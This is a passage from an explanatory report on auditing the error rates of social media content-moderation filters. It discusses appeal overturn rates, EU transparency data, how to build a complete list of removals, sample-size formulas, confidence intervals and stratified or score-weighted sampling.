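The overturn rate on appeal was much higher for cybersecurity removals than for bullying removals. But Facebook restored a larger share of all its bullying removals, because users appealed those about nine times as often. This table can't show which rule Facebook applied worse. Nearly all the cybersecurity removals might have been mistakes, or the few people who appealed might have been the few with a good case. Random samples of the removals under each rule would show which had the higher error rate, and Meta needs those samples anyway for its count of wrongful removals.

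In the same EU report, Meta says that it regularly audits random samples of decisions by its algorithms and its reviewers. But the accuracy figure it published there was the "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later reversed, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. Meta conceded that some restorations are not corrections of errors and that it does not restore every wrongly removed item, but called the rate "a directionally approximate indicator of accuracy". That description seems generous, because the rate depends heavily on who appeals.

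For ordinary content on Facebook, the automation overturn rate ranges by language from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7% and Italian at 23.1%. All 24 languages are above the combined rate of 4.1%. This is possible because the combined rate also covers Instagram and seems to include other kinds of action, such as closing accounts.

The language rates are also hard to reconcile with the appeals. Facebook made 19.3 million of its removals automatically. Even if all 786,000 restorations after a complaint were of posts removed this way, they would make up only 4.1% of the automatic removals, less than the rate for any single language. The language rates may leave out removals with no identifiable language, or include many posts that Meta restored without an appeal. For example, when Meta has removed many copies of the same post by mistake, one successful appeal can bring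 back the others too.

Either way, reading these rates as a ranking of the filter's performance could be badly misleading. The filter might make the most mistakes in Maltese, or Maltese might just have the most copies of a few wrongly removed posts.

### Other platforms in the EU

The European Commission's 2024 reporting template, which first applied to the second half of 2025, allows a wider comparison. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the precision that eight large platforms reported for their automated moderation. For the same half-year, Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, calculated the share of internal complaints that ended in a full or partial reversal. Precision, if a platform measures it properly, is much closer to "a self-graded error rate" than this share is, though Maynard calls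 the share the closest thing the law provides.

The table below compares three of the platforms. The last column, calculated from the formula for the overturn rate, shows how much more often users would have to appeal wrongful removals than rightful ones for both figures to be true, assuming appeals are decided correctly.

| | Wrongful-removal share implied by reported precision | Complaints reversed | Implied ratio of appeal rates |
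|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 2.4% | 46.2% | 35 |
| Snapchat | 6.0% | 11.8% | 2.1 |
| YouTube, user content | 13.7% | 9.6% | 0.7 |

Ranking the three platforms' filters by overturn rate reverses their ranking by precision. TikTok has the highest precision but also the largest share of complaints decided against it, while YouTube has the lowest precision and the smallest share.

Differences in who complains may explain some of this. In those six months, YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" and received about 7 million complaints in total. Large numbers of unfounded complaints would lower its overturn rate regardless of how good its filter is.

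The complaint and precision figures may not cover the same decisions. That is more plausible than TikTok users being 35 times as likely to appeal a mistake as a correct removal while YouTube users are more likely to appeal a correct removal than a mistake. Complaints can concern suspended accounts, decisions by human moderators, or posts that a platform refused to take down, whereas the reported precision is for automated moderation only.

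The platforms also seem to have calculated precision in different ways. The template includes accuracy (the share of all decisions that were right) as well as precision and recall, so readers can check whether they are consistent. Snapchat reported precision of 94% and recall of 95%. At those rates, for every 94 posts it rightly removed, it wrongly removed 6 and missed about 5. That is 94 correct decisions out of 105, or about 90%, and counting the permitted posts it correctly left up would only raise the percentage. Yet Snapchat reported accuracy of 84%, so it must have used different sets of posts for the three figures, averaged its results in different ways, or made an error.

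TikTok's figures fit together only if about 96% of the posts it tested broke the rules. YouTube's figures fit a test set in which about 1% of posts did, which could be a sample of everything on the platform. TikTok may have tested mostly posts that its systems had already removed, which would be a reasonable way to estimate precision but a poor way to estimate recall.

Under the same template, Facebook reported precision of 96% and Instagram 97%, both well above Meta's worldwide figures. The filters may be more precise than the human reviewers, or they may work better in the EU. Meta may also have derived the new figures from reversals, since subtracting the previous half-year's automation overturn rate of 4.1% from 100% gives 95.9%, though this may be a coincidence.

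Still, more than 4% of Facebook's EU removals may have been wrongful. If the rate were 4%, the items Facebook restored after complaints in the first half of 2025 would equal more than 80% of all its mistakes. That seems too high given how many users never appeal, unless human reviewers made many of the mistakes or many of the restored items had broken the rules.

Outsiders can't calculate the number of mistakes from even an accurate precision figure unless they know how many decisions it covers. Platforms must also send the EU a record of each moderation decision, and Trujillo and colleagues compared these records with the totals in the platforms' reports. For actions that TikTok took on its own initiative under its terms of service, the database had 169 million records, while TikTok reported 259 million. If 2.4% were mistakes, that would be 4.1 million mistakes by the database's count and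 6.2 million by TikTok's. YouTube reported about 30 million such actions on user content, while the database had fewer than 200,000.

### Veterans' benefits and unemployment claims

Platform totals do not show whether anyone appealed a particular mistake in the random sample. Public agencies that decide benefit claims can keep records that show this. Benefit decisions differ from a filter's decisions in many ways, especially in what the person stands to lose, but in both cases an appeal happens only if someone chooses to bring one.

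For example, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which rules on disputes over veterans' benefits, randomly selected 5% to 10% of its draft opinions for quality review. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Ames, Handan-Nader, Ho and Marcus (2019) compared the reviewers' findings with what later happened to the same cases on appeal. Because the selection was random, they could also measure the effect of the review itself. It had no appreciable effect on how often higher authorities sent cases back to the Board, though it should have made this less frequent if reviewers were catching the errors that mattered on appeal.

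An auditor who draws a random sample of a filter's decisions gets representative cases, but reviewers may still judge them badly. The Board's reviewers may have missed errors or applied a more lenient standard than the judges who heard the appeals. The study's two error rates are not directly comparable, though, because veterans chose which decisions to appeal.

The US Labor Department has kept similar linked records since 2001 in its Denied Claims Accuracy programme, which audits random samples of refused unemployment claims. With records like these, an analyst can compare the share of mistakes among audited refusals that claimants appealed with the share among those they did not. This comparison measures selection bias directly, while a platform's totals give only indirect evidence of it.

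Agarwal and colleagues doubt that platforms could do the same, because too few posts would appear in both the audit and the list of reversals. In a random sample of 1,000 of Facebook's EU removals, users would have appealed about 95 and Facebook would have restored about 33. Those 33 would be almost useless if divided among two dozen languages. But a sample of 10,000 would contain about 950 appealed removals and 9,050 others, enough for a decent comparison across the whole platform.

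## Defining the population and listing every removal

A random sample gives reliable results only for the list auditors draw it from. They must first decide which removals the result should cover, and then make sure the list contains all of them. A platform can improve its result at either stage without improving its filter, so auditors should write down their choices before anyone reviews a post.

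### Choosing the scope

Agarwal and colleagues recommend working within a "declared slice", which covers one rule, market, language, product, filter version, enforcement path and time window. The enforcement path is how a post was removed, such as through a classifier's score or a match with a known image. A result for one slice does not carry over to another. A platform that wants an overall figure can combine many slices, but it still has to define each one.

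Defining the population by rule is tricky because platforms relabel past removals. Facebook removed some posts in 2020 as violent content and later reclassified them as suicide and self-injury, according to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*. If auditors use the rule that the filter applied at the time, relabelling can't move posts in or out of the population. They also need a category for removals not listed under a named rule. *From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) examined Instagram's first report under the DSA, which gave a total of 76.3 million removals but listed only 4.9 million under named rules. An audit of the named rules alone would have missed 94% of the removals, most of them probably spam.

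Market and language are separate choices, because a user in Germany may post in Polish, and a filter that works badly in Polish will probably misclassify that post too. Trujillo and colleagues report that Snapchat generally does not track the language of posts, so it gave the EU its accuracy figures by country. On a platform like that, reviewers can note the language of each sampled post, but auditors can't draw a separate sample for each language until software has labelled the whole list.

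The filter version matters because an average across versions may not be accurate for any of them. Suppose a platform replaces its filter halfway through a month, and the wrongful-removal share falls from 8% to 4%. If both filters removed the same number of posts, the monthly share is 6%, which is too low for the old filter and too high for the new one.

Auditors should define the time window by the date of removal, not the date of posting. On Pinterest, half of the moderation decisions in late 2025 concerned content more than a year old, so a window based on posting dates would have left out much of what the platform removed. The date a removal reaches a public database is also unsuitable, because records can arrive late. Trujillo and colleagues found that X typically took 31 days to send its records to the EU. Auditors should also choose the window in advance, or the platform could pick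 a month that avoids an embarrassing bug.

### One mistake and 10,000 copies

An audit's unit can change its result even more than its scope does. In January 2022 Facebook removed a cartoon of Colombian police officers beating a man, which a user had posted 16 months earlier. A reviewer had mistakenly added the image to a match bank, a database of known images that software compares with users' posts. The software then removed every copy it found. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) reports that users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210. Meta reversed all the others after the Board took the case. The Board learned the total number of removals, but Meta did not let it publish the figure.

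Suppose a similar mistake removes 10,000 copies of a permitted cartoon in a week when the filter removes 100,000 posts altogether. The filter also wrongly removes 2,000 other posts, and none of the 90,000 posts other than the cartoon are copies of each other. With invented totals for accounts and views, the audit could give any of these results:

| Unit | Wrongful | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
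| Removals | 12,000 | 100,000 | 12% |
| Distinct posts, with copies counted once | 2,001 | 90,001 | 2.2% |
| Accounts that lost at least one post | 9,900 | 50,000 | 19.8% |
| Views before removal | 400,000 | 20 million | 2% |

A wrongful-removal share has to count each removal separately, because each of the 10,000 copies was a post that a user lost, regardless of whether the filter had made the same mistake elsewhere. The count of distinct posts is more useful to engineers, who can fix all 10,000 removals by deleting one entry from the match bank.

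Copies can also make a filter look more accurate than it is. Meta's *Content actioned* gives the example of spammers who share 10 million posts with the same malicious link. If the filter correctly removed them all in the same week, the share of removals that were wrongful would drop from 12% to about 0.1%, although the filter would be no better at judging anything else. The wrongful share counted over distinct posts would stay at 2.2%. A platform should therefore publish both figures whenever a few images or links account for many removals.

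Accounts are the right unit for counting the people whose posts were wrongly removed. They are less convenient for estimating the share of removals that were mistaken, partly because posts from one account tend to resemble each other, so a sample of whole accounts needs more posts to be as precise as a sample of individual posts.

Sampling by views suits estimates of how much rule-breaking content people see. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) explains that a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to be sampled this way than a post seen once. In an audit of removals, this method would rarely select posts that the filter caught early. The Colombian user's cartoon had three views when Facebook removed it. A post blocked at upload has none, so a sample of views could never include it.

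Auditors need to define "a post" because platforms count removals differently. When Facebook removes a post with four photos, it counts five pieces of content, one for each photo and one for the post, while Instagram counts one. The same wrongful removal would count as five mistakes on Facebook and one on Instagram unless the auditors convert both to whole posts.

Meta declined the Oversight Board's request to publish error rates for its match banks. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta argues that the banks are one part of a larger system, in which a later step may correct an earlier error. This is a good reason to judge final removals instead of bank entries, but a weaker reason to publish nothing, because auditors can sample final removals and still record which bank, if any, caused each one.

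### Removals missing from the list

The sampling frame is the list from which auditors draw, and in financial auditing, too, that list can be incomplete. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard from the body that oversees auditors of US public companies, points out that sampling recorded items cannot reveal the ones a company left out. A bigger sample does not help, because a missing item cannot be selected. To look for unrecorded sales, an auditor might instead start from shipping documents.

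A list of removals has an obvious gap if it omits uploads that the filter refuses. Meta leaves these out of its published counts and says that including them would increase its figures for spam and fake accounts, "likely by millions a day." Leaving them out makes the filter look worse than it is if nearly all the refusals are correct, but it hides the fault if a faulty rule is refusing permitted posts. The platform needs to log each refusal and save a small random sample of the uploads before discarding the rest. It should also link repeated attempts, since a user who tries five times to post one picture has lost only one post.

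Matches against known material may be logged separately from the classifier's decisions. In the invented week, a list built from the classifier's log alone would omit all 10,000 copies of the cartoon and give a wrongful-removal share of 2.2% instead of 12%. Every system that can remove a post should therefore write to one common list and record which entry or model triggered the removal.

Some systems do not log everything they remove. In 2019 Facebook disclosed that one of its systems, which dealt mainly with links, had not recorded certain removals if nobody tried to view the post within a week of its creation. The company could not work out how many removals it had missed. An audit based on that log would have underrepresented posts with small audiences, and there is little reason to assume that the filter was equally accurate on those posts. Instagram undercounted its automated removals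 of violent and graphic content in early 2020. Correcting the count raised the quarter's figure for that rule from 2.3 million to 2.8 million.

Account closures remove posts without a decision on each one. Meta can usually tell that an account breaks its rules without reviewing everything in it, and it doesn't count the posts removed this way. In the period covered by its third DSA report, Instagram closed 18.0 million accounts in the EU, more than the 12.1 million pieces of content it removed. These closures need a separate audit that samples accounts and judges the decision to close each one. If they were included in the audit of posts, one wrongful closure could be counted as thousands of mistakes.

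Account closures also affect posts that the filter had already removed. Suppose the platform deletes everything belonging to closed accounts, and 20,000 correctly removed posts disappear from the invented week's list. The wrongful-removal share then rises from 12% to 15%. Keeping every removal on the list, whatever later happens to the account, prevents this.

Bulk clean-ups are easy to overlook because a log may record each one as a single action. A platform might run one after adding an image to a match bank, since the software can scan existing posts as well as new ones. An audit that omits these jobs will miss mistakes like the one that took down the Colombian cartoon. The list should have a line for each removed post, marked with the job's number, so that auditors can report the result with and without that job.

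Restrictions on a post's visibility, like the ones TikTok added to its error rate, are not removals, although the author may lose most of the audience. A platform could exploit this difference to lower its wrongful-removal share. In the invented week, suppose it hides the filter's 10,000 least certain cases from recommendations instead of removing them. If 4,000 of these posts are permitted, the share falls from 12% to 8.9%, though those 4,000 users are still worse off than they should be. Auditors should draw a separate sample of such restrictions and publish its result beside the one for removals. They should count a post that only its author can see as removed.

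The last gap is posts that no longer exist, because users deleted them or platforms erased them under their retention rules. This probably biases the sample toward appealed posts, since a platform has more reason to keep a post while an appeal is open. In the extreme case, the platform keeps only appealed posts, and a random sample of what is left will just reproduce the overturn rate. In the EU, users of these platforms have six months to contest a decision, so the platforms have good reason to keep removed posts at least that long. Yet Appeals Centre Europe often never received the post it was supposed to judge.

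### Saving posts at the moment of removal

A platform can avoid much of this loss by drawing the sample as the filter works. Each time the filter removes a post or refuses an upload, software generates a random number and saves a copy if the number falls below a set limit. This happens before anyone can know whether the user will appeal or delete the post. With a limit of one in a hundred, the invented week would yield about 1,000 posts.

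The copy should include whatever a reviewer needs to apply the rules. The Colombian user posted the cartoon as a comment on someone else's post, so the picture alone would not show what the user was replying to. The platform should save the surrounding conversation, the caption, the date, the rule in force, the filter's version and score, and the notice sent to the user. Reviewers may have to work without some of these, but nobody can recover them later if the platform did not save them.

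Outside researchers can seldom list every removal themselves. *Doing Audits Right* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes samples of what users upload from samples of what remains after moderation. Researchers use the second kind more often because it is easier to get, but it lacks the posts a filter has removed. The EU's public database does not include those posts either, and more than three quarters of Meta's records there concern accounts rather than posts.

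Some sampled posts will still be unavailable. Auditors should not quietly replace them with others, because the missing posts may differ from the rest. A sensible test from the PCAOB standard is whether the conclusion would change if every missing item were an error. Suppose 40 posts in a sample of 1,000 are missing and reviewers find 60 wrongful removals among the other 960. The share of wrongful removals in the full sample is then between 6% and 10%. If the platform's error budget, the largest share it declared acceptable in advance, is 12%, the missing posts could not push the sample's share over it. With a budget of 8% they could, and the auditors would have to look for copies elsewhere. Under the standard, auditors should also consider why the items are missing.

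### Restored posts and filters without appeals

Selection must not depend on whether a user appealed or whether the platform has since restored the post. The audit is supposed to cover every removal, even if staff have already reviewed it on appeal or the post is back online. Restored posts include many of the platform's known mistakes, so leaving them out would understate the share of wrongful removals. If the platform in the invented week restored all 10,000 copies of the cartoon and then sampled only posts that were still down, the wrongful-removal share would be 2.2%.

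From July to September 2025, TikTok removed 204.5 million videos and reinstated 8.95 million, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. The reinstatements equal 4.4% of the removals, though some may be of videos removed before July. Leaving reinstated videos out of the population could easily halve the measured error rate of a fairly accurate filter.

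Reviewers should judge restored posts like any others, since not every restoration corrects a mistake. If auditors match reversals to removals, they should do so after drawing the sample.

Removals that users cannot appeal belong on the list too. Meta allows appeals "unless there are extreme safety concerns", according to its enforcement report. As of 2022, it let users register disagreement with many spam removals but did not offer a review. Filters that refuse uploads may show only an error message.

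These filters have no overturn rate, or one that covers only a few exceptions. A random sample is even more valuable for them than for filters with a working appeals process, because it may be the only regular source of corrections. For example, one of Meta's safeguards for match banks is an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses action on a group of matching posts after a small number of successful appeals. This safeguard can't work if users can't appeal.

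### Privacy, private messages and illegal images

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the UK law based on it allow a platform to keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and only for as long as it needs it. A small random sample with a fixed deletion date is therefore much easier to justify than an archive of every removed post. The platform can also hide names and faces that do not affect the decision. If a user has a right to have the saved copy erased, the auditors should record that post as unavailable.

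The law also affects who may see the sample. The DSA requires the largest platforms to give their independent auditors access to relevant data, and those auditors must justify their sampling method and sample size. In the UK, the Online Safety Act lets the regulator, Ofcom, demand information from platforms and have an outside expert report on them. Elsewhere, access often depends on what the platform will agree to.

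Private messages are harder to audit because the US Stored Communications Act restricts when platforms may disclose their contents to outsiders, and EU law protects the confidentiality of communications. With end-to-end encryption, the platform normally can't read the messages at all. Asking users for permission is often lawful, but it brings back selection bias because those who agree may differ from those who don't. The platform's own staff may be able to review some messages under strict controls. Otherwise, the audit should cover only public posts and be described that way. Meta likewise excludes private conversations on Messenger and Instagram from its sample of views.

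Child abuse images require the tightest limits. Possessing them is a crime in the EU, the UK and the US, with narrow exceptions, so a platform cannot simply copy them into a sample and send it to an auditor. US law requires platforms to report apparent child abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and, since 2024, to preserve what they report for a year. Meta sent the centre more than 2 million reports about shared photos and videos in the last quarter of 2025.

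These removals should stay on the list as a separate group. Staff who already handle such material lawfully can review a random sample inside the platform's secure systems, while outside auditors check the sampling and the decision records without seeing the images. This is weaker than independent review, and the published result should make that clear. Leaving the group out would be worse, because a false match can lead to a police report about an innocent person. The platform's lawyers need to approve the arrangement in each country, since the legal exceptions differ.

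### Testing the list

The simplest test compares the number of removals listed with a separate count from the systems that carried them out. Auditors should compare totals for each rule, language, day and type of post, because a missing batch may barely change the overall total. Meta's *Getting better at measurement* describes a periodic check of this kind against an independent system. Meta also estimates how far off its figures would be if a whole category, such as video, were missing, and checks the riskiest categories more closely.

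Meta says it calculates each published metric at least twice and investigates differences above 0.1%. That should catch most arithmetic errors, but if both calculations use the same incomplete log, they will produce the same wrong number. The second count has to come from a different source, such as the notices sent to users. The European Commission says hosting services in the EU must inform users of each removal and give reasons, though the law exempts some high-volume commercial spam.

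Published totals can provide a rough outside check on a platform's internal list of removals. In the second half of 2025, LinkedIn reported 4.0 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service, while the EU database contained 150,000. Facebook's figures were much closer, at 172 million in its report and 184 million in the database. A platform should be able to explain a large gap, though the gap does not prove that its internal list is incomplete.

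Timing is one possible explanation. For the period of Instagram's third DSA report, Sekwenz and colleagues found 18.0 million account closures in the report but only 12.6 million in the database. In the next period the gap reversed, with 18.5 million in the report and 23.7 million in the database. Over both periods, the totals differ by less than 0.5%. This may be a coincidence, but it would also happen if the database recorded many closures from the first period in the second. Auditors can avoid this confusion by assigning every action to the date of the decision.

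Even when the totals match, the list can contain errors that cancel out, such as 5,000 missing removals and 5,000 duplicates. Auditors should therefore also take individual removals known from another source and look for each one on the list. Meta, for example, checks that content that users appealed also appears in its log of enforcement actions. This check cannot find missing removals that nobody appealed or could appeal, so auditors should also look for removals recorded in user notices, refused uploads, match-bank records and the histories of closed accounts.

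Suppose auditors pick 300 user notices at random and find 291 of the removals on the list. About 3% are missing, and the nine missing removals may have something in common, such as a single product or a bulk clean-up. If all 300 are on the list, it is unlikely that more than about 1% of the removals with notices are missing. This result doesn't cover removals the platform sent no notice for, which need a test that doesn't start from notices.

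## Choosing the sample size and drawing the sample

Once the list of removals is complete, auditors can draw a simple random sample from it, in which every removal has the same chance of selection. Software assigns each removal a random number, and the auditors take, say, the 1,000 with the lowest numbers. If the platform saved copies of a random 1% of removed posts as the filter removed them, the auditors can draw from those copies instead, because a random sample of the copies is also a random sample of all the removals.

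The auditors should choose and record the software's seed, the starting value that determines its random numbers, before they draw the sample. Others can then repeat the selection. Without this safeguard, a platform could draw several samples and keep the one with the lowest rate of wrongful removals. If 4% of all removals are wrongful, the lowest rate among five samples of 1,000 will average about 3.3%.

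### How many removals to review

Take the platform from the earlier example, which wrongly removed 40,000 of 1,000,000 posts in a month. Its auditors don't know this number. They review 1,000 removals, find 40 wrongful ones and estimate a wrongful-removal share of 4%. Another sample could easily have contained 33 or 48, so they also need a confidence interval. A good choice is the Wilson interval. If *p* is the share of mistakes in the sample and *n* is the number of reviews, its two ends are:

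(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 95% confidence, *z* is 1.96. The interval here runs from 2.95% to 5.4%, or from about 29,500 to 54,000 wrongful removals. The number of removals on the list hardly affects these percentages as long as it is much larger than the sample, so the same result from a list of 100 million would give the same percentages.

To plan an audit, a simpler formula gives the number of reviews needed for a chosen margin of error *m*, where *w* is the expected wrongful-removal share:

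*n* = *z*²*w*(1 − *w*) / *m*²

With an expected share of 4%, a margin of one percentage point requires about 1,475 reviews. Halving the margin always quadruples the number of reviews, so a margin of half a point requires about 5,900. At one post a minute, these audits would take about 25 and 98 hours, which is not much for a company that removes a million posts a month.

The expected share can come from the last audit or from a small pilot. A bad guess changes the margin of error but doesn't bias the result. If the true share is 8%, 1,475 reviews give a margin of 1.4 percentage points instead of 1.

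Some samples in published audits are far too small to estimate a filter's error rate. Sekwenz and colleagues found that the accounting firm EY, which audits several platforms under the DSA, typically checked 25 items when there were more than 250 to choose from. If it found exceptions, it tested at least 15 more. EY used these samples to check whether something had a required attribute, such as being correct or valid, not to estimate an error rate. When 4% of removals are wrongful, 36% of random samples of 25 contain no wrongful removals.

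### When reviewers find few mistakes or none

Many textbooks give a simpler interval, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which relies on the bell-shaped normal curve. For 40 mistakes in 1,000 reviews, it runs from 2.8% to 5.2%, close to the Wilson interval. The simpler interval works badly when mistakes are rare. For one mistake in 300 reviews, it runs from −0.3% to 1.0%, although a share cannot be negative. The Wilson interval runs from 0.06% to 1.9%.

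If reviewers find no mistakes in the sample, the textbook interval runs from zero to zero, which implies certainty that the filter never errs. But if the true share of mistaken removals is 0.5%, about 22% of samples of 300 will contain no mistakes. The textbook interval will miss the true share in all of those samples, although a 95% interval is supposed to miss it only 5% of the time.

If a sample of 300 contains no wrongful removals, the auditors can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of all removals were wrongful. If 1% were wrongful, the chance of drawing 300 correct removals in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of reviews. The Wilson interval has a slightly higher upper end, 1.3%, because it allows for error in both directions. On a platform with a million removals, 1% would be 10,000 wrongful removals.

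Facebook has faced the same problem with rule-breaking posts that its filters leave up. Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, describe rules broken by as few as one post in 100,000. Reviewers label about 1,000 posts a day for each rule, so on many days they find no violations. Bootstrapping, a common way to measure uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the labelled posts, fails on those days because the resamples contain no violations either. The researchers instead calculate an upper limit on the violation rate from the filter's scores and up to 30 days of labels. Auditors who find no mistaken removals should likewise publish an upper limit on the error rate instead of reporting it as zero.

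Wei and colleagues argue that exact estimates are unnecessary when precision is close to 100%, because the system is then working well. That is reasonable for a small platform, but on a platform that removes 100 million posts, 99% precision means a million mistaken removals and 99.9% means 100,000.

### Giving each language its own sample

In the running example, language A has 800,000 removals, 2% of them wrongful, and language B has 200,000, 12% of them wrongful. A simple random sample of 1,000 will contain only about 200 posts in B, so the margin of error for B is about 4.5 points. In stratified sampling, auditors avoid leaving this to chance by deciding how many removals to draw from each language. They estimate the wrongful-removal share in each language and average the results according to the languages' shares of all removals:

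overall share = *W*₁*p*₁ + *W*₂*p*₂ + …

Here *W*₁ is the first language's share of removals and *p*₁ is the share of mistakes in its sample. Meta's method of measuring precision rule by rule and adding up the mistakes follows the same principle.

Under proportional allocation, each language's share of the reviews equals its share of the removals, so A gets 800 and B gets 200. Neyman allocation gives relatively more reviews to languages where the outcome is harder to predict. Each language's reviews are proportional to *W*√(*w*(1 − *w*)), where *W* is its share of all removals and *w* is the share of its removals that were wrongful. This is 0.112 for A and 0.065 for B, so A gets 633 of the 1,000 reviews and B gets 367.

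The table compares these methods and an equal split. The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's result and the true value.

| | Reviews in A | Reviews in B | Overall standard error | Margin for A | Margin for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 800 | about 200 | 0.62 points | ±1.0 | ±4.5 |
| Proportional allocation | 800 | 200 | 0.61 | ±1.0 | ±4.5 |
| Neyman allocation | 633 | 367 | 0.56 | ±1.1 | ±3.3 |
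| Equal allocation | 500 | 500 | 0.58 | ±1.2 | ±2.8 |

Neyman allocation is best for the overall figure but improves it only slightly. It improves the estimate for B much more. If the main purpose is to compare languages, an equal split is probably better still, and the overall figure will be almost as precise.

Auditors must weight the results. With the equal split, reviewers would find about 10 mistakes in A and 60 in B. That is 7% of the 1,000 posts they reviewed, but the correct, weighted estimate is 4%.

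Neyman allocation also requires a rough estimate of each language's error rate in advance. The auditors could review 50 removals in each language first, but a pilot that small will contain no mistakes in A about 36% of the time. The formula would then give A no further reviews. Wei and colleagues prevent this by adding one imaginary violation and one imaginary permitted post to each pilot before they calculate the allocation.

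### What the leaked Arabic figure means

A leaked Facebook figure suggests that a filter can perform very badly in one language. According to The Century Foundation's *Social Media War on Terror Unfairly Censors Palestinians and Arabic Speakers*, a 2021 memo stated that 77% of the content removed by the company's Arabic counterterrorism classifiers was found on review to be permitted. That would be a wrongful-removal share of 77%, or a precision of 23%.

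Two other accounts give the same number but attribute the errors to human moderators. One is MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press story based on documents that former Facebook product manager Frances Haugen disclosed. The other is Middle East Eye's *Facebook's Arabic language gaps leading to content suppression*, which also quotes Facebook's reply that it had seen no evidence of its classifiers making errors "at anything like that rate".

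York and McSherry (2026) write in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, a post for the digital rights group EFF, that algorithms incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. Taken literally, that is a false positive rate, which would mean Facebook deleted most ordinary Arabic posts. Another EFF post dates the document to 2020 and refers to posts that algorithms flagged, which may not all have been removed.

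The Century Foundation's version seems the most plausible, because a company that reviews a set of removals would naturally report the share that were wrong. The 77% does not appear to be an overturn rate for Arabic as a whole, since MPR News reports that Facebook found errors in nearly half of the Arabic takedowns that were appealed. It is unclear how many removals the company reviewed or whether it chose them at random. Even if the Century Foundation's version is right, the figure covers only counterterrorism removals, not everything Facebook removed in Arabic.

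An audit of the whole platform could easily miss a failure like this. Suppose that 5,000 of the million removals in the running example come from a counterterrorism filter in one language, and 77% of them are wrongful. A simple random sample of 1,000 removals would include about five from that filter. Correcting all of the filter's mistakes would lower the platform's overall wrongful-removal share by less than 0.4 percentage points, well within the sample's margin of error. A separate sample of 100 of the filter's removals would reveal the problem. If 77 of those were wrongful, the Wilson interval would run from 68% to 84%.

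### Languages with few removals

If a language has only a few hundred removals, auditors can review them all. If they review a sample instead, they need fewer posts than the usual formula gives, because the sample covers a large part of the list. If the usual formula gives *n* and the language has *N* removals, they need about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)/*N*). For example, if they expect 10% of 500 removals to be wrongful and want a margin of error of three percentage points, they need 218 reviews instead of 384.

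A complete review has no sampling error, but its result may be a poor guide to future months. If a language had 40 removals last month and four were wrongful, exactly 10% of that month's removals were wrongful. One more mistake would have made it 12.5%, so a small change next month will not show that the filter has become better or worse.

If a language has too few removals for a precise estimate, the auditors can combine several months or group similar languages. Grouping is riskier because good results in one language can hide bad results in another. If neither option makes sense, the platform should publish the wide interval and say that it is wide because there were too few removals.

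Sekwenz and colleagues warn that strata can become too numerous or too small to interpret. Crossing the EU's 24 official languages with ten rules would make 240 strata, leaving about four reviews for each in a sample of 1,000. It is more practical to guarantee a minimum number of reviews, such as 100, for each language than for each combination of language and rule. If 10 of 100 removals in a language are wrongful, the confidence interval for the error rate runs from 5.5% to 17.4%. That is precise enough to detect a very high error rate, but not to rank languages with similar rates.

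### Drawing more of the doubtful removals

A filter's mistakes are probably more common among posts that barely reached its threshold for removal. Auditors can give these posts a higher chance of selection, as long as they know the chance for every post they draw. They then use the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which weights each mistake by 1 divided by its chance of selection, so a mistake with a 1 in 200 chance counts as 200 mistakes.

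Suppose the running example's removals divide by score like this:

| | Barely reached the threshold | Scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,800 |
| Removals reviewed | 500 | 500 |
| Mistakes found | 110 | 10 |
| Weight of each mistake | 200 | 1,800 |
| Estimated wrongful removals | 22,000 | 18,000 |

The estimates add up to 40,000 wrongful removals, or 4%. If the auditors forget the weights, they will report 120 mistakes in 1,000 reviews, or 12%. Appeals have the same kind of selection bias, since mistakes tend to be overrepresented there too. The auditors can correct the bias in their sample because they set the chances of selection, whereas nobody knows how likely each user was to appeal.

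The gain in precision is modest, with a standard error of 0.59 points compared with 0.62 for a simple random sample. A split of about 250 low-scoring removals and 750 others would give the lowest standard error, 0.53 points. Reviewing 900 low-scoring removals and only 100 others would raise it to 1.27 points, more than double the lowest. Each mistake among the 100 would then count as 9,000 mistakes, so finding one more or one fewer would move the estimate by 0.9 points.

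In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Pinterest researchers Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe a system that estimates the share of views going to rule-breaking content. It samples posts according to both their views and a model's risk score. Across three policy areas, adding the risk score made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the samples. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, moderate use of the score made the confidence interval 46% narrower than sampling by views alone. With very heavy use, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with moderate use.

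The researchers also simulated a risk score that becomes less reliable. The intervals widened by up to 63%, but the estimates stayed almost unbiased. An audit with a poor score therefore needs more reviews to reach the same precision, but the score doesn't distort the result as long as the weights are right.

The weights cannot correct for posts that had no chance of selection. Pinterest's system assigns a typical score, such as the day's median, to posts that lack one, and adds a small minimum so that no post's chance falls to zero. Removed posts may also lack a classifier score if software removed them through a match bank, like the copies of the cartoon in the invented week.

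Auditors might reasonably sample posts in proportion to their views to examine more removals that had large audiences. A post with 10,000 views must then count one ten-thousandth as much in the wrongful-removal share as a post with one view. Without that correction, the invented week's result would be 2% instead of 12%. Posts with no views would also need a minimum chance of selection.

### How much work scores can save

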